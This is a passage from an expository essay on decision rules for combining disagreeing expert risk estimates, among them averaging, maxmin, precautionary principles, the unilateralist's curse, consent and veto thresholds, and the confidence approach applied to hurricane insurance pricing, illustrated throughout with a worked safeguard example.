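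Boyer-Kassem's view of voting seems to have shifted. He defended majority votes on grounds of robustness in a working paper, *Scientific expertise, risk assessment, and majority voting* (2016), but argued in *Scientific expertise and risk aggregation* (2019) that majority rule has significant drawbacks. A description of his project by the AXA Research Fund, which supported it, suggests that the best method for a panel depends on the threshold, how far the members' views diverge, and whether the aim is to be cautious or to find a middle position.

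Roussos (2020), in *Policymaking under scientific uncertainty*, cautiously recommends the linear pool but argues that every method of pooling probabilities depends on value judgements. These enter through the choice of scoring rule, since somebody has to decide which forecast errors matter most. But a decision-maker can at least publish the rule and the weights, whereas a committee member may never disclose their private threshold.

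A committee's vote can depend heavily on the question it is asked. In September 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked its vaccine committee whether to authorise a third dose of the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine for everyone aged 16 or over, and the committee voted no. The agency then added a question about people who were at least 65 or at high risk, according to RAPS's *FDA's adcomm process needs reform, researchers say*. Estimates of the benefits and harms for each age group would have covered both questions from the start.

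Committee members still value their votes. In interviews for the Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*, 87% of 30 participants gave voting the highest score for importance. Public votes are valuable partly because they expose the FDA to criticism when it decides against them. The FDA isn't bound by its committees, and in 2021 it caused controversy by approving the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm after a committee had voted against it.

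Such votes have become rarer. According to the newsletter *Worst Pills, Best Pills*, FDA advisory committees met 38 times in 2024 but only 11 times between January and 6 November 2025. The agency has increasingly turned to less formal expert panels. Craven (2026) reports in *Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate FACA requirements* that two specialists argue these panels may break the federal law on advisory committees.

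### When to ask for recommendations

Recommendations are the better input when experts can't give a meaningful probability. A harbour pilot may know from long experience that gas tankers shouldn't enter in fog, but have no idea how many collisions to expect in a million voyages. Forcing the pilot to give a number would only add error. The organiser can still recover some of the information that a vote discards by asking for the highest price at which the pilot would support a precaution. In the safeguard example, each expert would name their expected loss, and the average would again favour buying the safeguard. Experts can exaggerate these prices, just as they can exaggerate probabilities, and the method depends on everyone valuing the loss in the same way.

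Experts may also know more about the options than about the probabilities. An engineer might see that a different valve is cheaper and safer than the proposed one, which makes it the better choice whatever the probability of a leak. A panel that only estimated probabilities for the organiser's list of options would never mention that valve. The organiser should therefore ask for recommendations early, while there is still time to add options.

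Finally, the law or the public may require identifiable people to take responsibility for a decision. The committee then has to vote, but its members can write down their probabilities and thresholds first and publish them with the result. Instead of voting on the purchase, they could vote in advance on a rule to buy the safeguard if the average probability exceeds 2%. Each member would still be accountable for a public vote, and E's 20% estimate would have more influence than one vote against four.

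## Giving decisive weight to the most pessimistic credible expert

In a vote, E is one voice against four, and an equally weighted average gives E only a fifth of the influence. A more cautious decision-maker could let E's view settle the purchase alone, because wrongly ignoring E would cost far more than wrongly following E. The maxmin rule, one of the five methods compared at the start, has this effect. It favours the action with the highest score, where an action's score is its lowest expected value on any credible expert's view:

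score(a) = minᵢ EVᵢ(a)

Here EVᵢ(a) is the expected value of action a according to expert i. Buying the safeguard scores −20 and not buying it scores −200, so the decision-maker buys it, and would at any price below 200.

The rule judges each action by the view of whichever credible expert is most pessimistic about that action. "Follow the most pessimistic expert" is a fair summary only when all the danger lies on one side.

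### Where the rule comes from

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, two of the economists behind the duel example, proposed maxmin expected utility in 1989 for a person who can't settle on one probability and keeps a set of them. *Aggregation of Multiple Prior Opinions* (Crès, Gilboa and Vieille, 2010) points out that a very cautious decision-maker could use the experts' probabilities as that set.

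An older rule, maximin, compares only the worst outcomes and ignores probabilities. The worst outcome without the safeguard is a loss of 1,000, so maximin favours buying it at any price below 1,000, even if E had put the probability at one in a billion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives an extreme example, in which one option yields 7 in the first scenario and 6 in the second, and another yields 15 and 5. Maximin selects the first option because its worst outcome is 6 rather than 5, even if the first scenario is 99% likely.

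The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits maximin to cases where nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably, the decision-maker cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, the rejected options could have unacceptable outcomes, and the threats are realistic. He adapts these four conditions from John Rawls. The safeguard example arguably meets all four if 20 units is a minor expense and a loss of 1,000 is intolerable. It fails the second condition if the decision-maker badly needs those 20 units for something else.

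Hans Jonas reached a similar rule from moral philosophy in his 1979 book *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* (translated as *The Imperative of Responsibility*). He argued that modern technology could destroy humanity and that we can't predict its effects well enough to gamble, so we should "give the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss". According to Rendall's draft workshop paper *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk* (2017), Jonas meant this as advice about what to do, not what to believe. Jonas also restricted it to well-grounded possibilities of disaster.

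Rendall defends Jonas with an example adapted from the economist Martin Weitzman. One adviser puts the chance that your house will burn down this year at one in 10,000, and another puts it at one in 1,000. You think there is a 60% chance that the first adviser is right and a 40% chance that the second is. Extra insurance costs $200 and would be worth $500,000 to you after a fire. Its expected value is still about $230, so you should buy it.

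This is a good argument against acting on whichever theory seems most likely, but it doesn't establish the maxmin rule. The $230 comes from a linear pool with weights of 60% and 40%. Under the maxmin rule, you would pay up to $500, as if the second adviser were certainly right. Rendall argues for going further on practical grounds. He thinks people might gamble with humanity's survival too lightly if they did a new calculation each time, so a rule against such gambles could have better results.

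Official precautionary principles usually require less. The 1992 Rio Declaration states that governments shouldn't use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection against threats of serious or irreversible damage. A minister who followed it couldn't dismiss E merely because the other experts disagree, but could still decide that the safeguard wasn't cost-effective.

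### Peterson's weaker requirement

The philosopher Martin Peterson thinks a precautionary principle should guide what decision-makers believe rather than what they do. His 2007 ecumenical principle requires them to consider every expert's view, including the views of those with little prominence or influence. For yes-or-no beliefs, this means decision-makers must believe a claim if every expert believes it, may believe it if at least one does, and must not believe it if none does.

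E believes the catastrophe is more than 2% likely, so the decision-maker may believe that too and buy the safeguard. The other four experts believe the probability is 2% or less, so the decision-maker may instead agree with them and go without. The ecumenical principle therefore permits both choices, while the maxmin rule permits only buying. Keeping all five probabilities would also respect every expert's view, but the decision-maker would still need a rule for choosing when the probabilities span a range.

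Peterson applied precaution to beliefs because he had argued that using it as a decision rule conflicts with other basic requirements of rational choice. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent* argues that some of his premises are mistaken, so the principle can still guide choices.

Critics cited by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warn that applying precaution to beliefs, by systematically discounting reassuring evidence, will distort our picture of the world. Under the maxmin rule, the decision-maker can avoid this by acting on E's 20% without believing it.

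### A set of possible weights

Full maxmin and the linear pool are the two extremes of a larger family of rules. Crès and his co-authors describe a decision-maker who isn't sure how much to trust each expert. Instead of choosing one list of weights, the decision-maker keeps a set of acceptable lists, Λ. The score of an action is its lowest weighted average value:

score(a) = min over λ in Λ of Σᵢ λᵢEVᵢ(a)

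This rule is the linear pool if Λ contains only one list of weights, and full maxmin if Λ contains every possible list, including the one that gives E all the weight.

In the safeguard example, the weights don't affect the score for buying, so the choice depends only on the most weight that E could have. If the other four experts share the rest equally, the decision-maker buys whenever that maximum is above about 8%. Full maxmin is therefore far more cautious than it needs to be to justify this purchase. The differences become clearer if the safeguard costs 60:

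| Weight that E may have | Highest expected loss without the safeguard | Choice at a price of 20 | Choice at a price of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 6% | 15.8 | Go without | Go without |
| Exactly 20% (linear pool) | 43.2 | Buy | Go without |
| 10% to 40% | 82.4 | Buy | Buy |
| 0% to 100% (full maxmin) | 200 | Buy | Buy |

The main theorem shows that a decision-maker who uses a set of weights must accept that disagreement between experts can lower the average value of bets. Suppose one expert is certain that it will rain tomorrow and another is certain that it won't. One bet pays 1 if it rains, a second pays 1 if it doesn't, and a third option pays 0.5 either way. Each expert values one bet at 1 and the other at 0, an average of 0.5, which is the same as the sure payment. But a decision-maker who doesn't know which expert is right may value each bet at 0, the value given by the expert who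 is certain it will lose. The average value of the two bets then falls from 0.5 to 0.

Crès and colleagues allow disagreement to lower such an average but not to raise it. Their condition, Expert Uncertainty Aversion, requires that if every expert thinks an option is at least as good as a weighted average of some others, the decision-maker thinks so too. They assume that everyone values outcomes the same way and uses the maxmin rule, and that each expert may hold a range of probabilities instead of one. They prove that the decision-maker meets the condition exactly when they score actions with a set of weights.

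The decision-maker can therefore combine either the experts' beliefs or their valuations and get the same score. Bommier and colleagues' cautious method lacked this property because it could favour a different expert at each level of return. Here, each list of weights applies to all of an action's possible outcomes. An expert with a range of probabilities can thus report the lowest expected value of each action instead of the whole range.

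*Unanimity and the aggregation of multiple prior opinions* (Hill, 2012) derives the same rule from simpler conditions. It looks for a method that works for any opinions the experts might hold. The decision-maker's value for an action may depend only on the experts' values for that action, and the decision-maker must follow unanimous preferences. If there are at least three possible states of the world, the only methods that satisfy both conditions use a set of weights on the experts that stays the same whatever they say. In practice, this means choosing the limits on each expert's weight before seeing the estimates, so nobody can narrow them afterwards to exclude E.

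Hill also describes a softer version that penalises unusual weights instead of excluding them. Suppose the decision-maker subtracts one unit from the expected loss for every percentage point by which E's weight exceeds 20%. Giving E all the weight then yields an expected loss of 200 minus a penalty of 80, so the safeguard is worth up to 120, compared with 43.2 under the linear pool and 200 under full maxmin.

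*Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (*Econometrica*, 2016) extends the idea to people who also want different things. In its result, society averages its members' values and applies the maxmin rule to weighted averages of their probabilities. Society can then be uncertain only to the extent that its members disagree. None of these results shows how large the set of weights should be, which is the subject of the next section.

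### When the safeguard is dangerous too

So far, the safeguard has been harmless apart from its price. Suppose B now argues that the safeguard has a 25% chance of causing a different accident, also with a loss of 1,000, and passes the credibility screen. On B's view, buying has an expected loss of 270 (20 + 250). That is more than 200, which is still the worst expected loss of going without, so the maxmin rule now favours going without.

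The linear pool reverses too. If the other experts see no danger in the safeguard, its average expected loss is 20 + 250/5, or 70, compared with 43.2 for going without. The reversal alone is therefore no reason to prefer averaging. The two rules give different answers if A, C and D all adopt E's 20%. The average expected loss without the safeguard then rises to about 160, so the linear pool favours buying it. The maxmin rule still favours going without, because the worst expected loss is 270 with the safeguard and 200 without it. B alone can therefore block a safeguard that the other four experts consider well worth its price.

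The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong precautionary principles paralyse decision-makers, because measures against one risk often create others. Maximin can also give strange results, as in Sven Ove Hansson's example of a dying lake. Adding iron acetate would harm animals that drink the water, a loss of 5, while the death of the lake is a loss of 12. One group of scientists thinks the treatment will save the lake, a second thinks the lake will recover anyway, and a third thinks it will die either way. The worst outcome is a loss of 17 with treatment and 12 without it, so maximin favours doing nothing because the treatment might not work.

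Hansson accepts this as the precautionary choice. The minimax regret rule, which minimises the largest possible gap between the outcome we get and the best we could have had, favours treatment. Failing to treat a lake that could have been saved would leave us 7 units worse off than treating it, while treating it needlessly would leave us only 5 units worse off than not treating it.

Experts also disputed the harm from a precaution during the Covid-19 pandemic. The philosophers Nikil Mukerji and Adriano Mannino argued in 2020 that when a catastrophe threatens, we should follow the minority of experts who call for protection. They had in mind the few German experts who recommended everyday masks in late March. Reviewing their book in *Nikil Mukerji, Adriano Mannino*, Kraft (2020) objects that experts also disagreed about the harm from recommending masks. One virologist later said that recommending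 them at that time would have caused chaos. If we adopt the most pessimistic view of that harm too, we may end up siding with the majority again. Kraft also suspects that the argument relies on hindsight, since we now know that the pro-mask side prevailed.

Daniel Steel's version of the precautionary principle tests for this problem with a consistency requirement, which rules out any formulation that recommends against its own remedy. Suppose the principle calls for precautions whenever a credible expert gives a large loss at least a 10% chance. In the safeguard example, the principle then requires the safeguard because of E's warning and forbids it because of B's. Steel would tighten the standard of evidence only as much as needed to remove the conflict.

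There is more than one way to do that. If the standard becomes a 22% chance, only B's warning meets it, so the decision-maker goes without the safeguard. If it becomes a 1% chance according to at least two experts, D and E meet it and B doesn't, so the decision-maker buys the safeguard. Both standards are consistent, and it isn't obvious which is stricter. Steel's test is still useful because it requires the decision-maker to examine the dangers of the safeguard as carefully as those of going without it. His efficiency requirement, to choose the cheapest measure that passes, also encourages the decision-maker to look for a safeguard that avoids B's objection.

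In reply to such objections, Rendall accepts that nearly anything we do could conceivably end in catastrophe, and that we usually have no more reason to fear acting than abstaining, but he argues that a few threats, including climate change, are different. We have a well-supported account of how greenhouse gas emissions cause dangerous warming. We have nothing comparable for the suggestion by Neil Manson, a philosopher critical of precaution, that cutting emissions could cause a depression, then militarist governments and finally nuclear war. Rendall's reply works when one warning clearly lacks a mechanism, but it doesn't help the safeguard's buyer if B's mechanism is as good as E's.

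### Credibility, numbers and exaggeration

Under full maxmin, the credibility screen can matter more than anything else in the decision. If E fails it, the worst expected loss without the safeguard falls from 200 to D's 10, and the decision-maker goes without the safeguard. The best reply to this objection is that every method needs some screen. Courts already require one in EU law. According to *Managing the Pandemic*, the European Court of Justice expects authorities that invoke precaution to assess the risk comprehensively, using the most reliable scientific data available. The organiser can also set the credibility tests in advance, as an earlier section recommended. Using a set of weights also helps, because a doubtful expert can have a low maximum weight instead of complete control or none.

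Another objection is that full maxmin, like the range it uses, does not depend on how many experts agree. E's view would decide whether to buy the safeguard even if 99 other experts agreed with A.

Ignoring how many experts hold each view has some merit, since the organiser chose the panel and several members may rely on the same model. But independent agreement is evidence, and a set of weights can reflect it. Suppose no expert may have more than twice an equal share of the weight. On a panel of five, E can have up to 40%, so the decision-maker buys. On a panel of 25, E can have only 8%. If the other 24 average 0.4%, as A to D do now, the decision-maker narrowly decides not to buy.

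The rule also rewards exaggeration. The sincere E in the earlier example no longer needs to exaggerate, because an honest estimate of 5% gives an expected loss of 50, which is enough to justify buying the safeguard. But people who want the safeguard for other reasons, such as its manufacturer, have a reason to exaggerate, since any credible claim above 2% is enough. Opponents can also benefit by inventing a danger in the safeguard. If E says 20%, an opponent needs to claim only that the safeguard has more than an 18% chance of causing an equal loss. E can then respond by raising the estimate of the catastrophe.

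The defences described earlier, especially written reasons that others can challenge, therefore matter more here than under averaging. Limiting each expert's weight also helps on a large panel. If there are 200 experts and none can have more than twice an equal share of the weight, one expert's false claim of 100% adds about 10 units to the expected loss, compared with almost 1,000 under full maxmin.

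### The cost of repeated caution

A single unnecessary safeguard costs only 20 units, but a government receives many warnings. Suppose it faces 100 separate threats like the one in the example, each with one expert who puts the probability of catastrophe at 20% and four others whose estimates average 0.4%. Under full maxmin, it buys every safeguard, for 2,000 units. If the majority is right each time, those purchases prevent an expected loss of only about 400 units. For the policy to break even, the pessimist must be right in about one case in twelve.

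The economist William Nordhaus made a similar complaint about Weitzman's work on extreme warming. He warned that we would "drown in a sea of anxiety" if we treated every conceivable disaster as infinitely bad. Rendall replies that a global catastrophe would be an enormous but finite loss, so probabilities still matter. He would apply Jonas's rule only to a few apocalyptic risks, such as runaway climate change and nuclear war.

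This is the best reply to the problem of cost, but it depends on the list staying short. Rendall expects the list to grow as technology develops, and thinks extreme caution would then be reasonable. That conclusion seems hasty, because in the example 100 safeguards together cost twice as much as one catastrophe. With that many safeguards, the guaranteed minimum might no longer be acceptable, in which case Gardiner's conditions would not be met.

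Agencies that make many such decisions tend to interpret precaution less strictly. *The scientific nature of the linear no-threshold (LNT) model* quotes the International Commission on Radiological Protection as saying that precaution does not require zero risk or choosing the least risky option. The commission sets limits for thousands of workplaces and medical procedures, so it could hardly require either.

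### When any one actor can go ahead

The maxmin rule assumes that one decision-maker controls the outcome, but often several laboratories, companies or governments can each take a dangerous step alone. Suppose the five safeguard experts each run a company that could start the hazardous activity without the safeguard, exposing everyone to the same risk. Even if B, C and D accepted E's view and held back, A would still go ahead. The group would in effect be acting on its most optimistic estimate, A's 0.01%, without anyone having chosen that rule.

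Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It can arise even when the actors are unselfish and unbiased. Each wants to proceed only if the initiative is good for everyone, but judges its value with some random error. If the true value is negative, each additional actor increases the chance that somebody will misjudge it as positive.

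Let V be the true value, N the number of actors, and F(x) the probability that an actor's error is no greater than x. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one actor goes ahead is

P = 1 − F(−V)ᴺ

Suppose an initiative's true value, V, is −1 and the actors' errors in estimating it follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A single actor would go ahead by mistake about 16% of the time. With five actors, the initiative goes ahead 58% of the time, and with twenty, 97%. Bostrom and colleagues imagine twenty countries that can each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but the other does it anyway.

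*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with the related "winner's curse" in auctions. The winner is whoever valued the item most, so they have probably paid too much. Careful bidders therefore bid less than their own estimate of its value. Similarly, an actor about to proceed alone should ask why nobody else has. In 1859, many people could have released rabbits in Australia. Thomas Austin, a landowner who thought a few would do little harm, had a dozen or two sent from England, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

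### Vetoes and consent rules

One correction is to require consent from more than one actor. The table shows the same model with five actors. The true value is −1 in the middle column and +1 in the last.

| Actors who must agree | Harmful initiative goes ahead | Beneficial initiative blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (anyone can act alone) | 58% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 18% | 0.3% |
| 3 (majority) | 3% | 3% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 18% |
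| 5 (anyone can veto) | 0.01% | 58% |

Giving every member a veto works much like the maxmin rule, because an initiative goes ahead only if the most worried member accepts it. It also creates the opposite problem, since one member can block what all the others support. In Norse myth, the goddess of the underworld agreed to release the god Baldr if everything in the world wept for him, but one giantess refused. Bostrom and colleagues use this story to illustrate the problem, and they consider vetoes by the five permanent members of the UN Security Council a modern case, although national interests explain some of those vetoes.

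The best threshold depends on which mistake is worse. If harmful and beneficial initiatives are equally common, requiring four of the five actors to agree is best when allowing a harmful initiative is between about 5 and 150 times as bad as blocking a beneficial one. In the safeguard example, the loss is 50 times the price, so requiring four would be sensible and a universal veto would be too strict. If the actors had shared their evidence, they would probably make more similar mistakes, and the threshold would then matter less.

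A veto makes the group more cautious only if the default is safe. If all five experts had to approve buying the safeguard, A, the optimist, could block it and again decide the outcome. Organisers should therefore let members veto the dangerous activity and let a smaller number of them trigger protection. This doesn't resolve whether to cool the planet, since either choice could be disastrous.

Actors who can't organise a vote can still raise their own standards for acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how favourable an initiative should look before someone acts alone, assuming that true values vary around zero as much as the errors do. With two actors, each should wait for an estimate of at least 0.54, and with four, at least 1. They could also leave the decision to one member, even one chosen arbitrarily, such as the tallest, which would reduce the 58% in the table to 16%. Or each could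 imagine how the others would vote and respect the likely result.

In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines for resuming the work.

Deciding who should have a vote or a veto is harder. Giving one only to those who can act is simple, but it leaves out the public, who may bear most of the risk, and people who judged the activity too dangerous and so never developed the ability. Including a government that intends to proceed regardless of the result seems unfair to those that would abide by it.

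The main objection to these corrections is that lone dissenters have done a great deal of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the US military position in Vietnam was, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle, but reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that strong pressure to conform used to hold people back too much and is now weaker, at least in science. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses their concession to argue that unilateral action has mostly been beneficial.

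The historical record is also a poor guide to catastrophes, because hardly any of those dissenters could have caused one. A society can let people publish unpopular ideas and still require several governments to agree before any one government changes the climate.

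## Matching the degree of caution to the stakes

Full maxmin gives E as much power over a trivial purchase as over a vital one. If we divide the figures in the safeguard example by 1,000, the catastrophe causes a loss of 1 unit and the safeguard costs 0.02. The break-even probability is still 2%, so all five methods from the first section lead to the same choices.

Bradley and colleagues compare building a nuclear plant near a town with riding a bus without a ticket. Suppose an accident is as likely as a fine and 100,000 times as bad, and nuclear power is 100,000 times as valuable as a free ride. Anyone who maximises expected utility or follows maxmin must then treat the two choices alike, but it seems reasonable to be more careful about the plant.

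The decision theorist Brian Hill proposed a method for matching caution to the stakes in 2013, and the philosopher Richard Bradley developed it further. In their confidence approach, the stakes determine how many of the credible probabilities the decision-maker has to consider.

### How the confidence approach works

The decision-maker first arranges the credible probabilities in nested ranges. A narrow range gives clearer guidance, but a wide one is more likely to contain the true probability. Confidence in a range means how sure the decision-maker is that it contains the true probability, given the amount and quality of the evidence. The decision-maker only has to rank the ranges by confidence, and can't rank a narrow range above a wider one that includes it.

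The decision-maker next assesses the stakes, for example by the worst possible outcome, and decides how much confidence to require at each level of stakes. They then take the narrowest range that provides the required confidence and apply a cautious rule to it, such as maxmin. Zanetti (2023), in *Confidence in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, quotes Hill's comparison with statistics, where someone might use a 90% confidence interval when little is at stake and a 99% interval when a lot is.

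For the safeguard panel, the ranges could start from C's middle estimate:

| Confidence | Experts included | Range | Highest price worth paying to avoid a loss of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | C | 0.5% | 5 |
| Medium | B, C and D | 0.1% to 1% | 10 |
| High | All five | 0.01% to 20% | 200 |

Suppose the decision-maker requires medium confidence when the worst loss is below 100 units and high confidence above that. In the small version, the worst expected loss in the medium range is 1% of 1 unit, or 0.01. That is less than the price of 0.02, so the decision-maker does not buy. In the original version, the high range includes E's 20%, so the worst expected loss is 200 and the decision-maker buys.

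A defender of expected utility could object that this counts the stakes twice, because the figures already make the original catastrophe 1,000 times as bad. The reply is that the extra caution is there because we might have the probability wrong, and we have more reason to guard against that error when it could do more harm.

If the evidence is poor, even a range covering all five experts' estimates might deserve only medium or low confidence. A high-stakes decision would then need a wider range, in the extreme from 0 to 100%. With that extreme range, buying the safeguard would be the maxmin choice at any price below 1,000. The evidence could easily be this poor for an unprecedented catastrophe.

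The choice of the narrowest range matters too, especially when a panel has split into camps. Zanetti discusses Italy's earthquake hazard model, which combines 11 models. The two that the experts rated highest give rates of 4.75 and 6.1 a year for earthquakes of about magnitude 4.5. Someone who thinks one of these models is right has little reason to favour a figure halfway between the two, so Zanetti lets a range consist of separate pieces. If the safeguard's buyer finds E's reasoning as credible as C's, the narrowest range should include both 0.5% and 20%. The buyer would then choose the safeguard even in the small version.

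### Pricing hurricane insurance

In 2016, scientists at an insurance company asked Bradley and two other philosophers, Joe Roussos and Roman Frigg, for help with hurricane insurance. The three philosophers explain in *Environmental Decision-Making under Uncertainty* that the official database of hurricanes striking the US Atlantic coast contains only about 300 storms, too few for the usual statistical methods. Insurers therefore buy forecasts from modelling companies such as Risk Management Solutions (RMS), which averages 13 models.

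The models use different methods to predict how many hurricanes will reach land. Some extrapolate from past landfalls, while others first predict how many storms will form in the Atlantic. Some include temperatures in the Indian and Pacific oceans, which affect Atlantic winds. Scientists also dispute why there were fewer hurricanes in the 1970s and 1980s. If this was part of a natural cycle, a quiet period could return. Another explanation is that particles in the air, mainly from volcanoes, cooled the sea. In that case there is no such cycle, and models based on this explanation forecast more landfalls.

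RMS averages the models' probabilities, weighting each model by how well it predicts past hurricanes. The average doesn't show how far the models disagree, and the weights depend on scarce data and on the choice of scoring rule. Some insurers distrust the average enough to raise it, but they have no principled way to choose by how much.

Roussos, Bradley and Frigg (2021), in *Making confident decisions with model ensembles*, illustrate the confidence approach with made-up figures. An insurer sells a single policy that pays $100,000 if a hurricane hits Fort Lauderdale that year. Keeping $100,000 available costs $5,000, so the price must cover this cost plus the expected payout. Ten models give probabilities of a hit from 0.61% to 0.92%, with a weighted average of 0.72%.

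The insurer starts with the best-scoring model's 0.70% and adds the other models in order of their scores. It assigns the first four to low confidence, the next four to medium and the last two to high. It had planned to start the high level at the eighth model, but the modellers had built that one for another region, so the insurer moved the boundary to avoid relying on it. Because this policy is its whole business, the insurer rates the stakes at 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, which calls for medium confidence under its own rules. The narrowest medium range is 0.68% to 0.76%, and the insurer uses 0.76% because a higher probability is worse for it.

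The low and high rows below follow from the same figures:

| Method | Probability used | Minimum price |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 0.70% | $5,700 |
| Weighted average | 0.72% | $5,720 |
| Medium confidence | 0.76% | $5,760 |
| High confidence | 0.91% | $5,910 |
| Doubled average | 1.44% | $6,440 |

The differences look small because every row includes the same $5,000 cost. If 20 policies shared that cost, the minimum price of each would be $970 with the average, $1,010 with medium confidence and $1,690 with the doubled average.

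*Making confident decisions with model ensembles* concludes that inflating the average is baseless and wasteful. This conclusion is reasonable if the ten models cover the plausible probabilities, since none of them gives a probability above 0.92%. But the models could share an error, and then doubling the average might come closer to the truth. The example also relies on the model scores that the paper had just criticised, although it needs only the order in which they rank the models. When that order is unreliable too, the paper suggests adding models by their distance from the best one. If there's no defensible way to build nested ranges, the insurer has to use the full range.

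Bradley (2024), in *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain*, extends the approach to an insurer's capital and its choice of business. Insurers hold enough capital to keep the chance of ruin below some threshold. Bradley's insurer also chooses a level of confidence, and holds enough to stay below the threshold on every probability distribution in the matching range. It calculates a price for each policy in the same way:

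price ≥ the highest value of (μ + ισ) in the range

Here μ is the expected loss on the policy, σ is the standard deviation of that loss, and ι is a charge for risk, which depends partly on the cost of capital.

In one of Bradley's illustrations, an insurer has the same best estimates for hurricanes in Florida and earthquakes in Pakistan, but weaker evidence about the earthquakes. Its range of estimates for earthquakes is wider at each level of confidence, so the minimum price it should charge for earthquake cover is higher. If customers pay the same for both, the insurer should sell hurricane cover, unless it has already sold so much that it needs to diversify. Better research could lower the price of earthquake cover without changing the best estimate.

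Reinsurers, which insure insurance companies, provide another example. An insurer that considers three rival loss models needs about $10 million of capital to keep its chance of ruin at 0.2%. A reinsurer that trusts only one of them needs $8 million, so it can cover the rarest losses more cheaply. The saving is real only if the reinsurer is right to ignore the other two models. Otherwise, the deal moves the risk to a company with too little capital.

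These examples show how the method works, but they aren't evidence that insurers who use it do better.

### Three other compromises

A decision-maker can also mix the best and worst cases in fixed proportions. Without the safeguard, the worst expected loss is E's 200 and the best is A's 0.1. If the worst case gets a weight of α, the mixture is

200α + 0.1(1 − α)

This exceeds the safeguard's price of 20 once α is above about 10%. The rule is easy to explain, but it leaves out B, C and D. Some versions mix the worst case with the average instead. These favour buying the safeguard at any α, because the average of 43.2 is above 20.

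Smooth ambiguity aversion uses all five views but gives extra importance to the bad ones. The decision-maker assigns each expert a weight, transforms each expert's expected value with a curve that penalises large losses more than proportionally, and averages the results. Suppose the curve squares each expected loss. With equal weights, the average without the safeguard is

(0.1² + 1² + 5² + 10² + 200²)/5 ≈ 8,025

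The square root of 8,025 is about 90, so the safeguard is worth buying at any price up to that. At a price of 20, E needs only about 1% of the weight to justify the purchase, compared with 8% in the linear pool. Bradley and colleagues object that the rule needs numerical weights. Someone who can't settle on a probability for the catastrophe may find it just as hard to say that E has a 7% chance of being right, whereas the confidence approach needs only a ranking.

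Minimax regret, the rule that favoured treating Hansson's dying lake, also favours buying the safeguard. The worst regret from buying it is 19.9 units, if A is right, compared with 180 units from going without it, if E is right.

| Rule | Highest price worth paying |
|---|---|
| Linear pool | 43 |
| Mixture with 25% on the worst case | 50 |
| Smooth ambiguity aversion, squared losses | 90 |
| Minimax regret | 100 |
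| Full maxmin | 200 |

Minimax regret has no parameter to set, but its ranking of two options can depend on whether a third is available. At a price of 110, buying the full safeguard has a worst regret of 109.9 and going without has one of 90, so going without ranks higher. Now suppose someone offers a partial safeguard that costs 30 and removes 80% of the risk. On E's view its total expected loss is 70, so the worst regret of going without rises to 130, while that of buying the full safeguard stays at 109.9. The partial safeguard now ranks first, and the full safeguard ranks above going without, although the price and effect of the full safeguard are the same as before.

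### Testing every setting

A decision-maker can check how much their decision depends on the degree of caution, instead of choosing one degree. Athanassoglou and Bosetti did this for European Union research on solar energy in *Setting environmental policy when experts disagree* (2014). They used 14 experts' forecasts of what solar electricity would cost in 2030 if the EU kept its research spending constant, raised it by 50% or doubled it.

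They varied how far the experts' weights could depart from equality (from not at all to giving one expert all the weight) and how much the worst case counted in a mixture of the best and worst cases.

With equal weights, the expected net benefit was about $1.4 billion for constant spending, $7.8 billion for the 50% increase and $20 billion for doubling. Doubling was still best over most combinations of the settings. Constant spending was best only when both settings were very high, and the 50% increase was never best. Large gains required a cost below about 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, which most experts thought doubling had a good chance of achieving. But three of the 14 experts disagreed so strongly that doubling was never the best choice on their forecasts alone.

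In the safeguard example, the decision-maker buys the safeguard if the worst case gets at least 21% of the weight, no matter how far the experts' weights may depart from equality. Someone who thinks 21% is a modest amount of caution therefore doesn't need to argue about the exact settings.

Athanassoglou and Bosetti warn that when experts contradict each other, considering only small departures from equal weights can exclude every expert's actual view. If one expert says that a tank of water is freezing and another says it is boiling, every nearly equal mixture describes tepid water. The range of weights must then be wide enough to include each expert's view on its own.

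### Who decides how much confidence is enough

Roussos and colleagues would divide the work within an insurance company. Scientists would build the ranges, senior managers would decide how to measure the stakes, and the shareholders' appetite for uncertainty would determine how much confidence to require. This division is better than letting each underwriter adjust the probabilities privately.

Dividing the work is harder for a public catastrophe, because the people who choose the degree of caution may not be the ones in danger. Even in insurance, customers suffer if the company can't pay, so the UK regulator requires insurers to limit their risk of ruin to once in 200 years. The neighbours of a gas terminal have a similar claim to a say in how much confidence the government requires.

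The scientists' part isn't purely technical either. In the hurricane example, moving the boundary to avoid the doubtful eighth model raised the high-confidence price from $5,860 to $5,910.

### Consistency when the stakes change

Applying one policy to hurricanes, earthquakes and wildfires should make an insurer's decisions more consistent, but the answer can still depend on what counts as a single decision. Imagine 1,000 towns that each face a loss of 1 unit from the same event and could each buy protection for 0.02. A minister who considers the towns one at a time sees low stakes and protects none. If the minister considers them together, the possible loss is 1,000 and the price is 20, so the minister protects them all. With the linear pool or full maxmin, grouping the towns would make no difference.

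The minister should therefore count everything the same event could damage when assessing the stakes. Similarly, a large insurer shouldn't treat insuring each house as a separate low-stakes decision when one storm could destroy thousands.

Sharp boundaries cause a smaller problem. If the boundary is at 100 units, the decision-maker ignores E when the possible loss is 99 and follows E when it is 101. More levels of confidence would make this shift more gradual, but the decision-maker would have to justify more boundaries.

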